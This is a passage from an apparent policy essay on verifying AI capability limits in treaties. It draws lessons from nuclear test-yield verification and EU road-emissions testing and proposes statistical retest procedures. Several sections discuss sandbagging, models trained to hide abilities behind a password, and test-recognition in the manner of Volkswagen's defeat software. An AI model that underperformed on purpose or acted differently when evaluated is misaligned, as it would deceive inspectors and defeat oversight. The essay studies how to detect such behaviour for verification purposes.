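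Governments have mostly agreed to talk. After a September 2026 summit, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios and Reuters. The summit is not known to have produced an agreement for the two countries to test each other's models.

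## Nuclear yields and car emissions: two older regimes with an independent check

In 1988, after 14 years of uncertainty about the size of underground nuclear tests, the United States and the Soviet Union each sent scientists, by agreement, to the other's test site to measure an explosion from close up. The European Union similarly added a road test for cars because some met pollution limits in the laboratory but exceeded them in traffic. Both regimes have binding rules for a second measurement and a stated allowance for error, which a two-track AI test would also need.

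### The 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974, limiting underground tests of nuclear weapons to 150 kilotons. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 13 kilotons. Both countries said they would keep to the limit, but neither ratified the treaty until 1990. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains the technical reasons for the delay.

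An underground explosion shakes the Earth much as an earthquake does, and seismometers thousands of kilometres away pick up the waves. Analysts measure the size of a particular wave on the recording, correct for the distance and for conditions at the station, and get a magnitude *m*. They convert this to a yield *Y*, in kilotons, with a formula of the type

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

where *a* and *b* come from explosions whose yields they already know.

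Analysts had fitted the formula to the Nevada test site, using American and French explosions. The deep rock under Nevada is hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on cold, solid rock that transmits the waves well, so the same bomb produces a larger magnitude there. For illustration, suppose *b* is 0.75 and the Soviet rock adds 0.3 to the magnitude. The formula then overestimates every Soviet yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, so a legal 100-kiloton test looks like an illegal 250-kiloton one.

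Analysts therefore had to apply a correction, and its size could determine whether the Soviet Union appeared to be cheating. They could estimate the correction from the geology, but to confirm it they needed a Soviet explosion of known yield, and only the Soviets knew the yields.

The treaty's original protocol included a remedy: after ratification, the two sides would exchange geological data and the yields of two calibration explosions from each distinct testing area. Many experts questioned the value of this data, because neither side could check the yields the other declared. The US Senate failed to consent to ratification, partly because of doubts that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough, the same doubts that the data was meant to reduce. Governments negotiating an AI capability limit could avoid this deadlock by trying the reference protocol on each other's models before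 the limit takes effect.

### Scatter and bias

Even with the right correction, each estimate had a random error. The US State Department described the uncertainty as a factor of two, meaning that the true yield would lie between half and twice the estimate in 95 cases out of 100. For an estimate of 150 kilotons, that range was 75 to 300 kilotons.

Most seismologists thought they could reduce this uncertainty factor to about 1.5 by combining estimates from several kinds of seismic wave. If *n* methods each have an uncertainty factor of two and their errors are independent, the combined factor is 2^(1/√*n*), which is about 1.6 for two methods and 1.5 for three. But combining methods doesn't remove an error they all share, such as a wrong correction for the rock at the Soviet test site.

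In 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have central estimates above the treaty's 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. The same methods gave estimates above the limit for about as many American tests. If a country always tested at exactly 150 kilotons, about half of the estimates should be above the limit. Statistical studies, including an early one from the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, found the Soviet pattern consistent with compliance.

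The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that a factor-of-two uncertainty in yield estimates doesn't let a country count on testing at up to 300 kilotons undetected, because the country can't predict which way the random error will fall. Suppose the calibration is right and the other side objects to any estimate above 300 kilotons. A country that tests at 200 kilotons has about a 13% chance of drawing an objection on each test, and about a 74% chance of drawing at least one in ten tests. But an honest country testing at 150 kilotons also has a 2.5% chance on each test, or 22% over ten tests. If the parties to an AI agreement treat one extreme result as proof of cheating, they will accuse honest developers fairly often.

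The two governments also expected some tests to exceed the limit by accident, since designers can't predict a weapon's yield exactly. They agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them. This allowance was separate from the factor of two, which covered errors in measuring the yield.

The AI elicitation gap is more like the bias caused by the Soviet rock than like random scatter. A reference harness that suits a model badly will lower its score every time, and averaging more runs will make the score more precise without correcting it. Widening the tolerance to cover the bias would also let real violations through. For the nuclear tests, a better remedy was to measure a few explosions independently and use the results to correct the formula.

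### The 1988 experiment

At a summit in December 1987, the two countries agreed to design the Joint Verification Experiment. Its purpose, according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988), was to make it easier to agree on verification for the 1974 treaty. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the plan was for one explosion at each country's test site, with both countries measuring the yield on site.

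The American team used a method called CORRTEX. Workers drill a second hole beside the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb goes off, the shock wave spreads through the rock and crushes the cable, short-circuiting it at the point the wave has reached. Instruments at the surface record how quickly the working part of the cable gets shorter, which gives the speed of the shock wave. Scientists can calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock. The US government put the uncertainty at a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons, so an estimate of 150 kilotons would mean a yield of roughly 115 to 195 kilotons.

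The Nevada explosion, named Kearsarge, took place on 17 August 1988 and the Semipalatinsk one on 14 September. The agreement required both yields to be between 100 and 150 kilotons, in the range where accuracy mattered most. Preparations took months, and in June the Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once* reported that 34 American technicians were at the Soviet site and that six Soviet scientists had already been in Nevada for three other tests.

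On the day of the second explosion, the White House said in a statement, also in the Reagan Library, that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive. The White House had already called CORRTEX its preferred method, and it is very unlikely to have studied that day's data closely before issuing the statement.

The Soviet explosion also let seismologists check their correction. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined estimates from waves that travel through the Earth's interior and waves that travel along its surface. They got 113 kilotons, within the agreed range. They took their calibration curves from earlier work rather than fitting them to this explosion. Testers get the same protection when they report results on held-out tasks.

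The experiment supported seismologists' earlier estimate of the difference between the two sites, although individual magnitude readings remained as scattered as before. This made the case for CORRTEX less clear than the White House suggested. The Office of Technology Assessment had argued a few months earlier that seismic methods could be about as accurate as CORRTEX once someone had calibrated the Soviet site, without foreigners attending every test. On that view, one or two on-site measurements were valuable mainly because they would make the cheap remote ones trustworthy.

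Some participants thought the measurements mattered less than other results of the visits. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, said the main result was the chance to get to know the American physicists. But relations between the two governments had been improving since 1985, which had made the visits possible, so it is hard to tell how much trust the experiment itself created.

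### Which tests gave a right to measure

Under the new protocol of June 1990, each country's right to monitor the other's nuclear tests depended on the planned yield. Above 35 kilotons, it could send inspectors to take rock samples and check the geology. Above 50 kilotons, it could also measure the yield with cables in a nearby hole, as in the 1988 experiment, and record the explosion at three seismic stations inside the testing country. The testing country could install equipment to keep the cables from picking up secrets about the weapon's design.

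Both figures are far below the limit of 150 kilotons, which made it difficult to avoid inspection by declaring a false yield. If a country declared 45 kilotons and set off 160, it would avoid the measurement from the nearby hole, but seismologists abroad would still record the explosion. With calibrated instruments and an uncertainty factor of two, their estimate would be below 75 kilotons less than 2% of the time.

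An AI agreement could also give inspectors the right to a maximal-effort test well below the threshold, but the parties would need a measure to trigger it. A developer can't plan a model's hacking score the way a weapons designer plans a yield. The reference score would be a poor trigger, since sandbagging lowers it. Computing power used in training might work better because developers know it in advance and inspectors may be able to check it, though it is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

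The United States never used its new rights on a Soviet explosion, because the Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990 and the treaty came into force that December. The United States went on testing until September 1992, so Soviet and later Russian inspectors had explosions to measure. The rules had taken 16 years to settle, and they were in force for less than two years before the last American test.

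### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

A single explosion releases a fixed amount of energy, and a seismologist's skill affects only how accurately that energy is estimated. An AI tester's skill, however, changes what the model achieves, as GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. Two teams measuring the same explosion should therefore get closer results as their instruments improve, but two elicitation teams with different ideas may not.

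The parties would also have to combine AI test results differently from yield measurements. If one team measures a yield of 110 kilotons and another measures 130, the best estimate is probably somewhere in between. If one team gets a model to solve 30% of hacking tasks and another honestly gets 60% on the same tasks, the model can solve about 60% in the right conditions, and an average of 45% would be misleading.

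Nuclear calibration also lasts longer, because the rock under Semipalatinsk will be much the same in ten years, while a reference protocol's elicitation gap may widen with each generation of models.

Hiding a big explosion is also much harder than hiding an AI model's ability. A country can muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which can make the low-frequency signal 70 times smaller. But the Office of Technology Assessment judged that nobody could secretly build a cavity big and strong enough to muffle an explosion above 10 kilotons. The treaty's limit was 150 kilotons, so muffling would not have helped a country break it secretly. No similar barrier is known for AI models, and researchers have used ordinary training to hide abilities in them.

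The Office of Technology Assessment suggested moving to any stricter nuclear limit in steps. The two countries could start at 10 kilotons, which existing methods could monitor well, while building a network good enough to monitor 1 or 2 kilotons. They would then lower the limit once they had experience with the network. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the strongest nuclear verification systems had all followed weaker ones. This supports starting with a modest system for AI too.

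Baker is fairly optimistic about verifying AI treaties, but mainly because he thinks inspectors could learn to check computer chips. One of his example rules would stop a training run when the model's hacking ability reached a certain level, "as measured by some objective benchmark". Nuclear history is little help in finding such a benchmark, because the 1974 negotiators already had a physical quantity to limit, explosive yield.

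### How Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

The official laboratory test for cars was a good reference protocol in many ways. The car stood on rollers while a driver followed a schedule of speeds, and instruments analysed the exhaust. The schedule was the same for every car, so laboratories could compare their results. Manufacturers also knew exactly what would happen in the test.

Volkswagen put software in its diesel cars that used this knowledge to detect emissions tests. It monitored steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. On rollers, for instance, a car can reach motorway speed without anyone turning the steering wheel. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emission controls fully, and otherwise it reduced their effect. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that in normal driving the cars emitted up to 40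 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

Engineers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, had detected the problem by fitting portable analysers to two Volkswagens and a BMW and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and the other 5 to 20 times, although both had met it in the laboratory. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the road too, which showed that a diesel car could meet it under those conditions.

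The gap alone did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated. For more than a year the company blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and it recalled cars for a software update that made little difference when regulators retested them. It admitted cheating only after American regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. AI inspectors who could publish a discrepancy but not delay an AI model's approval might wait much longer for an explanation.

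### A laboratory test, a road test and a permitted excess

The EU had started work on a road test before the Volkswagen scandal, which probably added urgency. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) dates the working group to January 2011. *Real Driving Emissions*, a history by the industry association AECC, dates the adoption of the test procedure to May 2015 and the first numerical limits to October, a few weeks after the scandal broke.

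That reason was a more general gap between laboratory and road emissions. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016) notes that cars built to the Euro 5 and Euro 6 standards emitted substantially more on the road than on the official cycle, and that NOx from diesels was the main problem. A manufacturer can produce this gap by tuning an engine for the speeds and temperatures the test uses, without any software that recognises the test.

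New types of car now need to pass both tests. A new laboratory cycle took effect in 2017, at about the same time as the binding road limits. In the road test, a driver takes the car through urban, rural and motorway traffic with an analyser attached to the exhaust. Portable analysers are less accurate than laboratory ones, so the EU multiplies the laboratory limit by a "conformity factor" to set the road limit. For diesel cars, the laboratory limit is 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. ICCT (2016) gives the first planned factors as 2.1 and then 1.5, and DieselNet's *EU*, a reference page on emission rules, reports the later reduction to 1.43.

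| New types of car from | Conformity factor for NOx | Road limit for diesel cars |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | None, monitoring only | None |
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| January 2020 | 1.43 (originally 1.5) | 114 mg/km |
| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 mg/km |

The factor of 2.1 combined two allowances. The 2016 regulation describes it as a way to let manufacturers adapt gradually, while the factor from 2020 was supposed to cover only the extra uncertainty of portable analysers, which the Commission put at 50% of the limit at the time. So of the 110% excess allowed in 2017, 50 points were for measurement error and 60 were to give manufacturers time to adapt. An AI agreement might need a similar concession at first, but the parties should state it separately from the tolerance for measurement error, or nobody will know how accurate the test is.

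Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors in court. In December 2018 the EU's General Court annulled them, ruling that the European Commission had no power to loosen a limit set by the EU's lawmakers. The Commission responded by asking those lawmakers to put factors of 2.1 and 1.43 into the law, and pointed out that the road test itself remained in force. In January 2022 a higher court, the Court of Justice, overturned the judgment because the cities had no right to bring the case, so it left open whether the factors were lawful. The cities' concern is valid for any agreement with a tolerance, because a body that can set the tolerance by itself can also move the threshold.

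Better instruments later justified a smaller margin. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Clean Mobility*, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, reviewed more than 550 tests and concluded that the margin could fall from 0.43 to 0.23. (The announcement gives the long-term aim as a conformity factor of zero, which would ban all emissions, but presumably means a margin of zero.) The 2023 rules cut the margin further, to 0.1. The parties to an AI agreement could also review their tolerance regularly, but a new harness may just as easily widen the differences between testers as narrow them.

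The road test seems to have worked. The Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023) calls it a "game-changer" for NOx, based on checks on cars since 2016. The Centre belongs to the Commission, which wrote the rules, so its verdict isn't independent, but the data come from measurements rather than manufacturers' declarations.

### Who may retest a car, and what follows a failure

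A car that passes when it is new may pollute more later, or the manufacturer may have specially prepared the tested car. The EU therefore also tests cars that people already own. The European Commission (2018) extended these checks to road emissions so that the limits would apply throughout a car's normal life.

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/443* (2023) requires a car's manufacturer and the national authority that approved the car to carry out checks. It also allows other countries' approval authorities, official test laboratories, the Commission and qualified outside organisations to carry out parts of these checks. Several bodies with different interests can therefore test a car, and the authority that approved it can't stop the others from doing so.

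If any of them finds that a family of similar cars fails, it must notify the approving authority without delay. That authority informs the manufacturer, and a set procedure follows for assessing and correcting the failure, which can lead to a recall. Under the EU's general law on vehicle approval, the Commission can also fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules.

If the approving authority and the authority that found the failure can't agree, the regulation requires them to start a formal dispute procedure under the general law. It mentions only disagreements between approval authorities, so an environmental group that found a failure would seem to need a national authority to take its side. An AI agreement would need to specify whether a university or a company with a surprising result could start a dispute or would have to persuade a government first.

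The regulation also gives testers information that the West Virginia engineers didn't have. Cars may legally reduce their emission controls in some conditions, for example to protect the engine. Manufacturers must now describe and justify each such "auxiliary emission strategy". They must also identify the software version with a checksum, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code. Newer cars signal when an auxiliary strategy is running, so an independent tester who gets a high reading can check whether a declared strategy explains it.

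Something similar would help AI inspectors. A developer could list the conditions in which its system refuses requests, switches to a weaker model or uses less computation, and the system could mark each answer affected by one of those conditions. Inspectors could then rule out several innocent explanations for a low score before suspecting sandbagging. But the list would cover only what the developer knew about and chose to declare, and a model can learn behaviour that nobody programmed.

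### Where the car comparison breaks down

The road test samples normal driving and doesn't look for the worst case. The 2016 regulation bans driving "in a biased manner", which means using extreme driving to make a car pass or fail. The elicitation track is biased in this sense, because inspectors look for the conditions in which a model does best.

Each approach suits the harm it is meant to prevent. Air pollution comes from the total of millions of ordinary journeys, so it matters little if a car pollutes heavily on a rare fast climb in cold weather. With a dangerous AI capability, a single skilled user who finds the right prompt or retrains the model may be enough to cause the harm. An AI equivalent of the road test would sample ordinary customers' requests and could miss the danger entirely.

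The conformity factor also cannot serve as a model for the size of the elicitation gap, because AI testers have no reference instrument for measuring a model's true maximum capability. Engineers can estimate a portable analyser's error by comparing it with a laboratory instrument on the same exhaust, and they used this comparison to justify reducing the margin.

Inspectors can also borrow a car from its owner without the manufacturer knowing which one they chose, while among AI models only those with open weights allow this. A car that pollutes does so in normal driving, so a portable analyser and an ordinary journey were enough to raise suspicions about Volkswagen. But a model with a hidden ability to attack computer networks could answer everyday questions for years without showing it.

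## How a disagreement between the tracks leads to a retest

An AI agreement would need a duty to respond to conflicting results, like the duty EU car authorities have. Rerunning the same test would rarely be the right response, because it settles a disagreement only if chance caused it, and chance caused few of the disagreements in the cases so far.

| Disagreement | Main cause | Would repeating the same test settle it? | What settled it, or could have |
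|---|---|---|---|
| Three institutes' scores for Llama on school mathematics | Output limits and answer-extraction code | No | Sharing code and logs |
| gpt-oss's scores on GPQA Diamond with various prompts | Probably chance | Yes | More runs |
| GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 | Memory features of the harness | No | Publishing both scores with labels |
| Cedar's and Oak's scores with and without a password | Training to hide an ability | No | Training on correct examples from the right test |
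| GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizons | Different ways of counting cheating | No | A scoring rule agreed beforehand |
| DeepSeek V4's lag of two or eight months | Choice of benchmarks | No | A common list of tests |
| Soviet nuclear yields | Random error, plus an uncertain correction for the rock | Only the random error | A measurement on site |
| Volkswagen's laboratory and road emissions | Software that recognised the test | No | Regulators' refusal to approve new models |

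Rivals bound by a capability limit would probably be as slow to explain a discrepancy as Volkswagen was, so a retest procedure needs deadlines and a penalty for missing them.

### Four triggers

The procedure outlined here is an illustration built from these cases, and its deadlines are guesses about how long the work would take.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings. Verifiers first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site or activity more closely, then use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases they may demand a pause, and the enforcing parties may impose part of a penalty. This order is sensible, but the proposal is mainly about chips and data centres, and it doesn't specify which test to run when two scores conflict, which depends on what the conflict is about.

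| Trigger | Remedy | Who does the work | Deadline in working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parties dispute how to score some runs | Score the stored logs again, without new runs | A panel that neither party employs | 10 |
| Two reference scores differ by more than the tolerance | Compare code and logs, fix the fault, rerun the protocol | Both laboratories, then a third one | 15 |
| Only the elicited score crosses the threshold | Freeze the winning configuration and run it on held-out tasks | International staff, while both parties watch | 30 |
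| The elicitation gap is larger than for comparison models | Look for the cause with earlier copies of the model and further training | A joint team with access to the weights | 60 |

If several triggers apply at once, the parties should start at the top of the table, because scoring the logs again takes almost no effort and may remove the other disagreements. The deadlines are comparable to the 14 business days that OpenAI allowed for extra tests of gpt-oss and the 20 that the EU's code describes as appropriate for most evaluations. Finding the cause of a gap takes longest because the team may have to train several models.

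### When two reference scores differ

Suppose an agreement sets its threshold at 50% on a test of 200 tasks. The tested party runs each task once and reports 41%, or 82 tasks. The inspectors do the same and report 44%, or 88 tasks. The parties need to know whether ordinary variation could explain the 3-point difference.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formulas. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error of its score, a measure of how far chance typically moves it, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Each laboratory's standard error is about 3.5 points. The standard error of the difference between their scores is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or about 4.9 points. Two honest laboratories would get scores within 9.7 points (1.96 standard errors) of each other 95% of the time, so scores of 41% and 44% are consistent.

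This calculation assumes that each laboratory drew its own 200 tasks from a large supply, and that one might have drawn an easier set. On the reference track both run the same tasks, so this kind of luck cancels out. Miller recommends comparing the results task by task instead. If only the first laboratory's run solved *b* of the tasks and only the second's solved *c*, the standard error of the difference is approximately

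√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

The parties need the result of each task to judge whether headline scores of 41% and 44% agree, because the standard error of the difference depends on how many tasks the two laboratories' results differ on. If the results were unrelated, they would differ on about 98 tasks, and the standard error would be 4.9 points. But a model tends to solve the same easy tasks and fail the same hard ones each time. If the results differ on only 20 tasks, 7 one way and 13 the other, the standard error falls to 2.2 points, and the 3-point gap is still ordinary variation. If they differ on just six tasks, and the model solved all six in the inspectors' run, the standard error is 1.2 points. All six would fall on the same side by chance only about 3% of the time, so there is probably a fault affecting those tasks.

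A tolerance that depends only on the standard error also makes careless measurements agree with almost any other result, because their standard errors are large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) avoids this by fixing in advance which differences are too small to matter, and it checks the method by comparing two samples from the same model. This check is useful because, as *evalci* (2026) points out, a model can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two different models.

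The parties to the imaginary agreement might decide to ignore differences of up to 5 points. They would then accept two scores as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely between −5 and 5. When the results differ on 20 tasks, the interval is −0.7 to 6.7, so the difference could be zero or more than 5 points. The laboratories therefore run every task five times. If the difference stays at 3 points, the interval shrinks to about 1.4 to 4.6, which indicates a real difference that is small enough to ignore.

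Standard errors are easy to underestimate, especially when tasks come in groups. If ten hacking tasks use the same simulated network, one mistake about the network may make a model fail all ten. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, another researcher found that typical reported standard errors are 40 to 60% too small. If the parties based a 95% tolerance on standard errors that far off, 24% to 43% of honest pairs of results would trigger a retest, instead of 5%.

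When the scores differ too much, the laboratories need to find the fault quickly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that two laboratories could make a model produce exactly the same output by using the same random seeds, processing requests in the same batches, and doing the arithmetic with whole numbers, so that the order of operations can't change the rounding. They could then start looking for the fault at the first token that differed.

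This would work best for questions with short answers, because an agent's results also depend on things such as server response times. Converting a model's weights to whole numbers might change its score slightly, so the protocol would have to specify the converted version. The laboratories would still need several runs with different seeds, because two identical runs give only one sample of the model's behaviour.

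### Fixed tasks and new tasks

Even if the results of 41% and 44% agree, they may not show that the model is below the 50% threshold. The usual 95% confidence interval around 44% runs from 37.1% to 50.9%. Whether this is the right interval depends on what the agreement is supposed to limit.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the tasks in the test, averaged over many runs. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all tasks of that kind, including those nobody has written. The two estimates may be the same, but the estimate of generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test might contain unusually easy or hard tasks.

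An example from Miller shows the difference. The tasks range evenly from those a model never solves to those it always solves, so its average score is 50%. One third of the variance in a single run comes from which tasks are in the test, and two thirds from the model's inconsistency on each task. More attempts reduce only the part due to inconsistency. For 200 tasks, the standard errors are:

| Attempts per task | On these 200 tasks | On new tasks of the same kind |
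|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 points | 3.5 points |
| 5 | 1.3 points | 2.4 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points | 2.2 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.0 points |

With ten attempts per task, a model that scores 47% has an interval of about 45.2% to 48.8% on the fixed tasks, so it is below the threshold. On new tasks, the interval extends up to 51.4%, so the model might not be below the threshold. Both statements are correct, and each government could quote the one it preferred.

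The reference track should probably use benchmark accuracy, because the parties have agreed on the benchmark's 200 tasks and don't have to argue about which other tasks count as similar. But an attacker won't stick to the test's tasks, so the elicitation track should use new ones and accept the wider interval. NIST's *New Report* notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. The same could be true of two results for one model.

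Keller and colleagues also recommend a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each task's difficulty and each AI model's ability. In tests on 22 AI models and three benchmarks, it gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but only with extra assumptions about the data. Rival governments could argue about those assumptions for months, so a plain average seems safer for the official score.

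The elaborate method could still help plan a retest. According to NIST, models averaged about 83% on both a set of problems about data tables and a set about logical fallacies. They were more likely to give different answers to the same question on the fallacies, while their scores varied more between questions on the tables. Extra attempts at each question would therefore be more useful for the fallacies, and extra questions for the tables.

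### When only the elicited score crosses the threshold

Now suppose the inspectors' elicitation team tries 20 configurations, each a different combination of prompt, harness and further training. The best one scores 50.5% on 200 tasks. The team reports that it has pushed the model over the limit.

This may be pure luck. If every configuration had a true success rate of 44% and their errors were independent, each score would have a standard error of 3.5 points. The highest of 20 scores would be on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, which is 44 + 1.87 × 3.5, or about 50.5%. The chance of at least one score reaching 50% would be nearly two in three. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, a name that *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) traces to auctions for oil leases, where the winning company tends to be the one that overestimated the oil most.

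The effect is smaller if all the configurations run on the same tasks, because an unusually easy set raises every score together. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the expected best score falls to about 48.6%.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, using eleven open models and exam questions in mathematics and law. They used software to search for better prompts and compared several ways of reporting the result. When they chose the best prompt and scored it on the same questions, the score exceeded their reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and the search method. The largest average excess, 5.2 points, came from a random search with the smallest budget.

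The winning prompt scored above Zhang and colleagues' reference value partly by luck and partly because it really was better. The reference value describes a rule that picks among the prompts almost at random, giving a prompt that scores 40% only about 10% more weight than one that scores 30%, so it is close to the average for the whole list. An attacker would use the best prompt available, so inspectors should want that prompt's true score rather than the average. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their figures mix luck with real differences between prompts. Their simulations isolate the luck more clearly and show that its effect grows with the number of prompts searched.

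A tested party can exploit the same effect in reverse. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how developers tested many private versions there and published only the best. Meta tested 27 before it launched Llama 4. A government under a capability limit would instead want to report only its lowest score. If it ran the reference protocol 20 times on a model with a true rate of 44%, that score would be around 37.5%. The parties should therefore register every official run before it starts and count all of them.

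The remedy on the elicitation track is to freeze the winning configuration and run it on held-out tasks. The team hands over the exact prompts, harness, settings and retrained weights, and nobody changes them after that. It doesn't matter whether the team tried 20 configurations or 2,000 beforehand, because only one reaches the held-out tasks.

The number of held-out tasks determines how much the result can prove. Suppose the parties want at most a 5% chance of clearing a model whose true rate is 50%, and an 80% chance of clearing one whose true rate is 44%. The formula is

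*n* = ((1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.44 × 0.56)) / 0.06)²

or about 430 tasks. The 0.06 is the difference between the two rates, and the other figures come from the chosen error rates. If the team submits three frozen configurations instead of one, it has three chances to be lucky. Keeping the overall error at 5% then takes about 610 tasks.

Few tests of AI agents have as many as 430 tasks. METR's suite has 228 and Cybench has 40. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests holding out 20 to 30% of tasks, though it says the absolute number matters more than the percentage. At those rates, getting 430 held-out tasks would mean writing about 1,400 to 2,150 in total.

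Running each task several times reduces the number of tasks needed. In Miller's example, 200 tasks with five attempts each are about as informative as 430 tasks with one attempt each. But repeated attempts add nothing if the model always solves some tasks and never solves the others. When each task would take a person several days, preparing even 200 could cost millions of dollars, so the parties may have to accept a wider margin of error.

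If the held-out run confirms the higher score, the parties know that the reference protocol underestimates this model, and they can write a new version of it. The new version should include settings that any customer can use, like those that raised Astra's score. It could also include a fixed training step that specifies the examples and the number of rounds. The score under the new version would become the compliance score, so a rival's improvised work still wouldn't decide compliance directly.

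### When the gap is unusually large

An elicitation gap can be suspicious even if both scores are below the threshold. Suppose a model scores 25% under the reference protocol and 45% after elicitation, while five comparison models given the same elicitation gain an average of 8 points, with a standard deviation of 4. The first model's 20-point gain seems far outside their range.

But five models are too few to establish what is normal. If honest models' gains follow a bell curve, the 95% range for one more honest model is

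8 ± 2.78 × 4 × √(1 + 1/5)

or from about −4 to 20 points, so the suspicious gain is only just inside it. With 20 comparison models and the same average and spread, the upper end would be about 17 points, and a gain of 20 would trigger an investigation. Twenty similar models may not exist at the frontier. The parties may have to use older or smaller ones, which make less reliable comparisons.

The investigation should begin by asking the developer to explain the disagreement, since the developer may know that its model needs a certain harness. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites arms control studies that found permanent consultative commissions useful for this kind of clarification. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the inspectors, the joint team tries the controls from the sandbagging experiments, such as testing earlier copies of the model. The team should train the model on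 correct examples from every subject in the test, since the blue team cleared Oak after training it on the wrong subjects.

If the team finds that a poor harness caused the gap, the protocol needs a new version. If it finds a hidden ability, the team can use the same training to look for a configuration that crosses the threshold, and then run the held-out test. If it finds no cause within 60 days, the parties could move the model's next inspection earlier without calling the gap a violation.

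### When the parties dispute the scoring

A scoring dispute may not affect the outcome, and the panel can check this in an afternoon by calculating the score twice, once with every disputed run counted as a failure and once with every disputed run counted as a success. If the model solved 82 of the 200 tasks without dispute and 12 more are in question, its score is between 41% and 47%. Both figures are below the threshold, so the panel can close the case.

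With 30 disputed tasks, the range is 41% to 56%, so the panel has to rule on them. It should apply the protocol rules in force during the test, even if everyone now thinks they are bad. Where those rules don't cover a case, the panel needs a default that the parties chose earlier, such as counting an exploit as a failure on the reference track. Any improvement to the rules should apply only to later tests.

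Better statistics can't replace the panel. *SOTA or Luck?* similarly points out that removing selection bias from a score does not show that the score measures the right thing.

### Who has to prove the case

On 430 held-out tasks, chance can easily move a score by 4 points. A tested party that has to prove its model is below 50% therefore needs a score under 46%, and a challenger that has to prove the model is above 50% needs a score over 54%. If the score falls between these, neither side can prove its case, so whichever side has the burden of proof loses. Doubling the number of tasks only narrows this range to about 47% to 53%.

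METR's example protocol put the burden of proof on the developer, and there are good reasons to do the same in a treaty. The tested party has the weights, knows how it trained the model, and gains from any ambiguity. But on the elicitation track, the tested party would have to prove that no method can push its model over the limit, and the gpt-oss study showed how hard that is even for a company trying honestly.

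A fairer rule would divide the burden of proof. The tested party would have to prove that its reference score is below the threshold, and a challenger would then have to prove its claim on held-out tasks. But a challenger who needs 54% will miss many real violations. A frozen configuration with a true rate of 52% will fall short about four times in five. Parties that worry more about missed violations could set the threshold a few points lower, as long as they do so before anyone has a score.

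The burden should also shift when a party obstructs the test. A developer's refusal to give agreed access could count as proof of the challenger's claim, and the claim should lapse if the challenger fails to hand over its configuration on time.

### What happens to the model meanwhile

A retest of 30 working days takes about six weeks, which is a long time to keep a leading model out of use or leave a dangerous one in use. The emergency pauses in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* would shut down some or all of a party's AI computing clusters, possibly at a high economic cost.

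A reasonable compromise is to pause only the steps that can't be undone. Until the retest was over, the developer wouldn't publish the weights or copy them to new sites, but existing customers could keep using the model. A model that hadn't been released yet would be held back until then. If every challenge led to a full pause, a rival could stop a competitor's best model just by making a claim, but if no challenge led to any pause, the tested party would have a strong incentive to delay the retest.

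This doesn't help much if the danger is that the government itself will use the model for hacking, since it could do so during the six weeks. The agreement could require a full pause when a challenger shows the panel a serious capability directly, such as a complete attack on a simulated network. A score of 50.5% that might be luck shouldn't be enough to trigger a full pause.

### How often a rival may ask

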